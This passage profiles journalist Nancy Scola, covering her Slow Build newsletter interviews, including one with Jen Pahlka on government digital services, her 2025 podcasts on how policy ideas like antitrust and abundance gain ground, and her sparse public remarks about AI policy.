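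Scola complained that policymakers have too little faith in human ingenuity, including their own, and that few of them want to try new ways of doing things. Proposals to make Congress less partisan, for example, usually stop at having Republicans and Democrats sit in alternate seats for the State of the Union address. She suggested getting out a whiteboard and coming up with other ideas.

She was more or less asked for one criticism of each side, so their balance isn't much evidence of where she stands. The content of the criticisms is more informative. She wanted companies to consider consequences earlier and government to experiment more. Someone who holds both views could support or oppose most technology bills. She was also rather generous to policymakers, because plenty of laws pass before anyone has worked out how they will operate. One of her own interviews that summer included a good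 example.

### Slow Build

Scola told TheBridge there was room for more journalism about what is "both frightening and fascinating about tech, all at once". She described Slow Build, her attempt at such journalism, as an email newsletter with original reporting, analysis and recommendations of things to read and listen to.

Scola gave up a salary to start it. A University of North Carolina podcast covered her reasons for leaving Politico, and its description calls such a move "daunting". In the TheBridge profile, Scola said journalism is one of the most honourable things people do and "also a bit of a mess". She was trying to persuade other journalists to take charge of their personal finances, and recommended a budgeting program.

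The newsletter's archive page, Scola's *The Interviews*, lists eight conversations from 2021:

| Date | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Judd Legum, who writes the newsletter Popular Information | Holding Facebook to account |
| 2 July | Margaret O'Mara, a historian of Silicon Valley | The geography of technology |
| 16 July | Micah Sifry, co-founder of techPresident | The lost opportunity of online politics |
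| 23 July | Jen Pahlka, founder of Code for America | Government's trouble with digital services |
| 30 July | Matt Perault, formerly of Facebook | Leaving the company |
| 6 August | Daniel Kreiss, a professor at UNC | Polarization |
| 20 August | Jer Thorp, a data artist | People-centred data |
| 13 October | Lilliana Mason, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins | Political identity |

None of the eight interview titles mentions AI, and two of the interviews are about Facebook. Scola's guests included Sifry, her former boss, and Kreiss, who had co-written the study behind her 2017 article on technology company staff in political campaigns. The interviews came out weekly from mid-July to early August and then less often, with nearly eight weeks between the last two. Her New York magazine profile of Lina Khan appeared that autumn, so she may have been busy with magazine work. The Knight First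 Amendment Institute still lists her as the newsletter's publisher and says she teaches journalism and strategic communications at Georgetown's business school.

The interview *Why government's still struggling with digital, with Jen Pahlka* best shows how Scola asks questions. Pahlka started Code for America in 2009 to bring people with technical skills into state and local government, and later served as the federal government's deputy chief technology officer. Scola introduces the subject with her own opinion that "modernizing government technology" may be the phrase with the widest gap between how boring it sounds and how much it matters to people's lives.

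Pahlka thought the trouble was "not really technology". In her view, the people who write policy work separately from the people who carry it out, and often miss that carrying out a policy is how you learn to get it right. Scola asked whether a badly designed policy sometimes makes it impossible to build a system well.

Pahlka's example was Proposition 47, which California passed in 2014 and which made theft of less than $950 a misdemeanor. After the state legalized marijuana two years later, Code for America found a way to pull the relevant marijuana convictions out of the state's database automatically. The same method doesn't work for theft because the database has no field for the value of the stolen goods. A record might say that someone stole a camera in 2003 without naming the model, so no program can tell whether the camera was worth $950. By 2021 Code for America was asking governments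 to consult it before they wrote laws like this. Scola told TheBridge that policymakers think about who a law will help, and the people who wrote Proposition 47 presumably did, but they still chose a threshold that nobody could apply automatically to old cases.

Scola twice suggested explanations that Pahlka didn't fully accept. Scola brought up a tweet claiming that tax-preparation companies had objected to a redesign of the tax agency's website because it made filing directly too easy. She said she couldn't vouch for the story, and asked how often people actively want government technology to fail. Pahlka agreed that such people exist, but thought the bigger problem was well-meaning people who "can't get out of our own way". Scola then asked whether that year's faulty websites for vaccine appointments supported Pahlka's case. Pahlka didn't think so. She said California had been short of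 vaccine, and its rollout looked pretty good by early summer. Scola edited the interview for length and could easily have cut either exchange, so she deserves credit for keeping both.

She also asked about Jared Kushner's Office of American Innovation. Pahlka, who strongly disliked Trump, thought Kushner's office had done well enough simply by protecting the U.S. Digital Service, a federal team that Code for America had inspired. The team spent those years working on how agencies hire, a problem Pahlka considered fundamental. Scola asked why some people would call that record a failure but didn't give her own verdict.

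A week earlier she had interviewed Sifry, who explained why his hopes from 2008 hadn't worked out: "We didn't anticipate how much capital could adapt." The headline, "The lost opportunity of online politics", is probably Scola's own, since Slow Build was her publication. It suggests she shared some of his disappointment, though she may just have been summarizing him. Her 2017 article on campaign embeds had arguably covered one form of the adaptation he meant.

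Perault told her it would have felt "inauthentic" to leave Facebook and wake up the next morning denouncing it. Former employees who turn on a company are often more useful to reporters, because they have something to reveal. Scola interviewed Perault, who hadn't turned on Facebook, ten weeks after running an interview with Legum, a persistent critic of the company. Kreiss told her that polarization, a common theme in Washington, is a "lazy" way of thinking about the world that draws attention away from power, status and white supremacy. Scola had talked to TheBridge about how to "ratchet down the partisanship" in Congress, so she was publishing an objection to something close to her own framing.

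### How ideas gain ground in Washington

In 2025 Scola appeared twice on The Realignment, a politics podcast hosted by Marshall Kosloff. For her second appearance, the podcast billed her as a journalist focused on "the battle of ideas in Washington" and did not mention technology.

The July episode was titled "How to Win the New Ideas War in Washington". According to The Realignment, she and Kosloff discussed what determines which new ideas win, how mainstream and alternative media shape policy, and which ideas were rising six months into Trump's second term. They used Khan and the revival of antitrust as their case study.

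It is a good case because the idea gained influence so quickly. From about 1980, American courts and officials judged business conduct mainly by whether it harmed consumers, usually through higher prices. In 2017 Khan, then a law student, published an article arguing that this test overlooked the power of Amazon, a company known for low prices. Four years later she was running the FTC. Very few law students who write clever articles get to put their ideas into practice, so something besides the argument must have helped.

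Scola's choice of subjects suggests what she thinks made the idea spread. She has profiled Khan, who took it into office, Matt Stoller, who campaigned for it from outside, and Gail Slater, a conservative who supported it for partly different reasons. She also told Robertson in 2023 how much power little-known staffers have. Together these suggest that an idea needs organisers and people in the right jobs, and that it spreads further when a second faction finds its own use for it. This is an inference from her articles, and she may put more weight on the media than they suggest.

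Money probably matters too. The notes to the July episode include a job advertisement from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, for its programme on "Abundance and Growth". Abundance is the idea that government should make it much easier to build things such as housing and power lines. Washington hosted a conference on abundance that September, and Scola returned to the podcast to discuss it alongside the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the new right, and the Anti-Monopoly Summit.

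The Realignment's topic list for this episode includes how far the three events contradicted each other and why it is hard to hold a bipartisan gathering when politics is so divided. Anti-monopolists tend to blame powerful companies for high prices, while people in the abundance movement are more likely to blame zoning rules and slow permits. Many national conservatives share the anti-monopolists' hostility to large technology companies but disagree with them about most other things. Scola and Kosloff also talked about politicians who use ideas to build a personal brand. If that is common, an idea can gain supporters in Congress who would drop it once it stopped being useful to them.

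In a third, more technical podcast that year, Scola talked for 50 minutes with Thibault Schrepel, who runs a Stanford project on computational antitrust. PodcastAI's *Stanford Computational Antitrust* dates the episode to 25 September. Computational antitrust means using data analysis and AI to enforce competition law. Taiwan's competition agency, for example, uses such tools to review mergers, monitor prices and detect cartels, according to Rephonic's *Stanford Computational Antitrust*. Scola was the only journalist among the eight guests listed for the year in *A Year in Review* (Schrepel, 2025), and most of the others came from competition agencies.

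They discussed which stories deserve more attention from researchers in the field and how institutions adapt or fail to adapt, which was also the subject of her conversation with Pahlka. People in this field discuss AI mainly as a tool for officials to use, whereas the bills before Congress in late 2026 are about how officials should control it.

She most recently appeared as moderator of the 2026 debate on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, according to ITIF's *Creative Discussion*.

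### Her few remarks about AI

In January 2025 Scola posted on the social network Bluesky that Biden's AI executive order would prove "a surprisingly significant moment in the political timeline". This quotation comes from a copy of her feed, so it is less reliable than quotations from her published interviews.

It isn't clear which order she meant. The natural reading is the 2023 order on AI risks, which Trump revoked that same month, but Biden signed another AI order on 14 January that directed federal agencies to make public land available for large data centres. If she meant that one, she was commenting on the day's news, and the significance she saw might have concerned energy, land or the cost of building AI.

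If she meant the 2023 order, "political timeline" suggests she was thinking about its place in the history of AI politics, perhaps as the point when the White House accepted responsibility for the risks or when the two parties began to disagree about them. Trump's later return to testing models before release would give her prediction some support. Either way, she doesn't explain in the post why the order's significance would be surprising or say whether she thought the order was good, and calling it significant doesn't imply that she did.

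Scola does not appear to have made any public statement about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, or about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The closest she has come is her 2023 prediction to Robertson about how a second Trump administration would treat AI safety. That was a forecast about politicians, and it doesn't show whether she thinks the dangers are serious or thinks Washington is exaggerating them. Her complaint that innovators treat consequences as an afterthought could apply to AI companies, but she made it more than a year before ChatGPT came out, in an interview where AI never came up.
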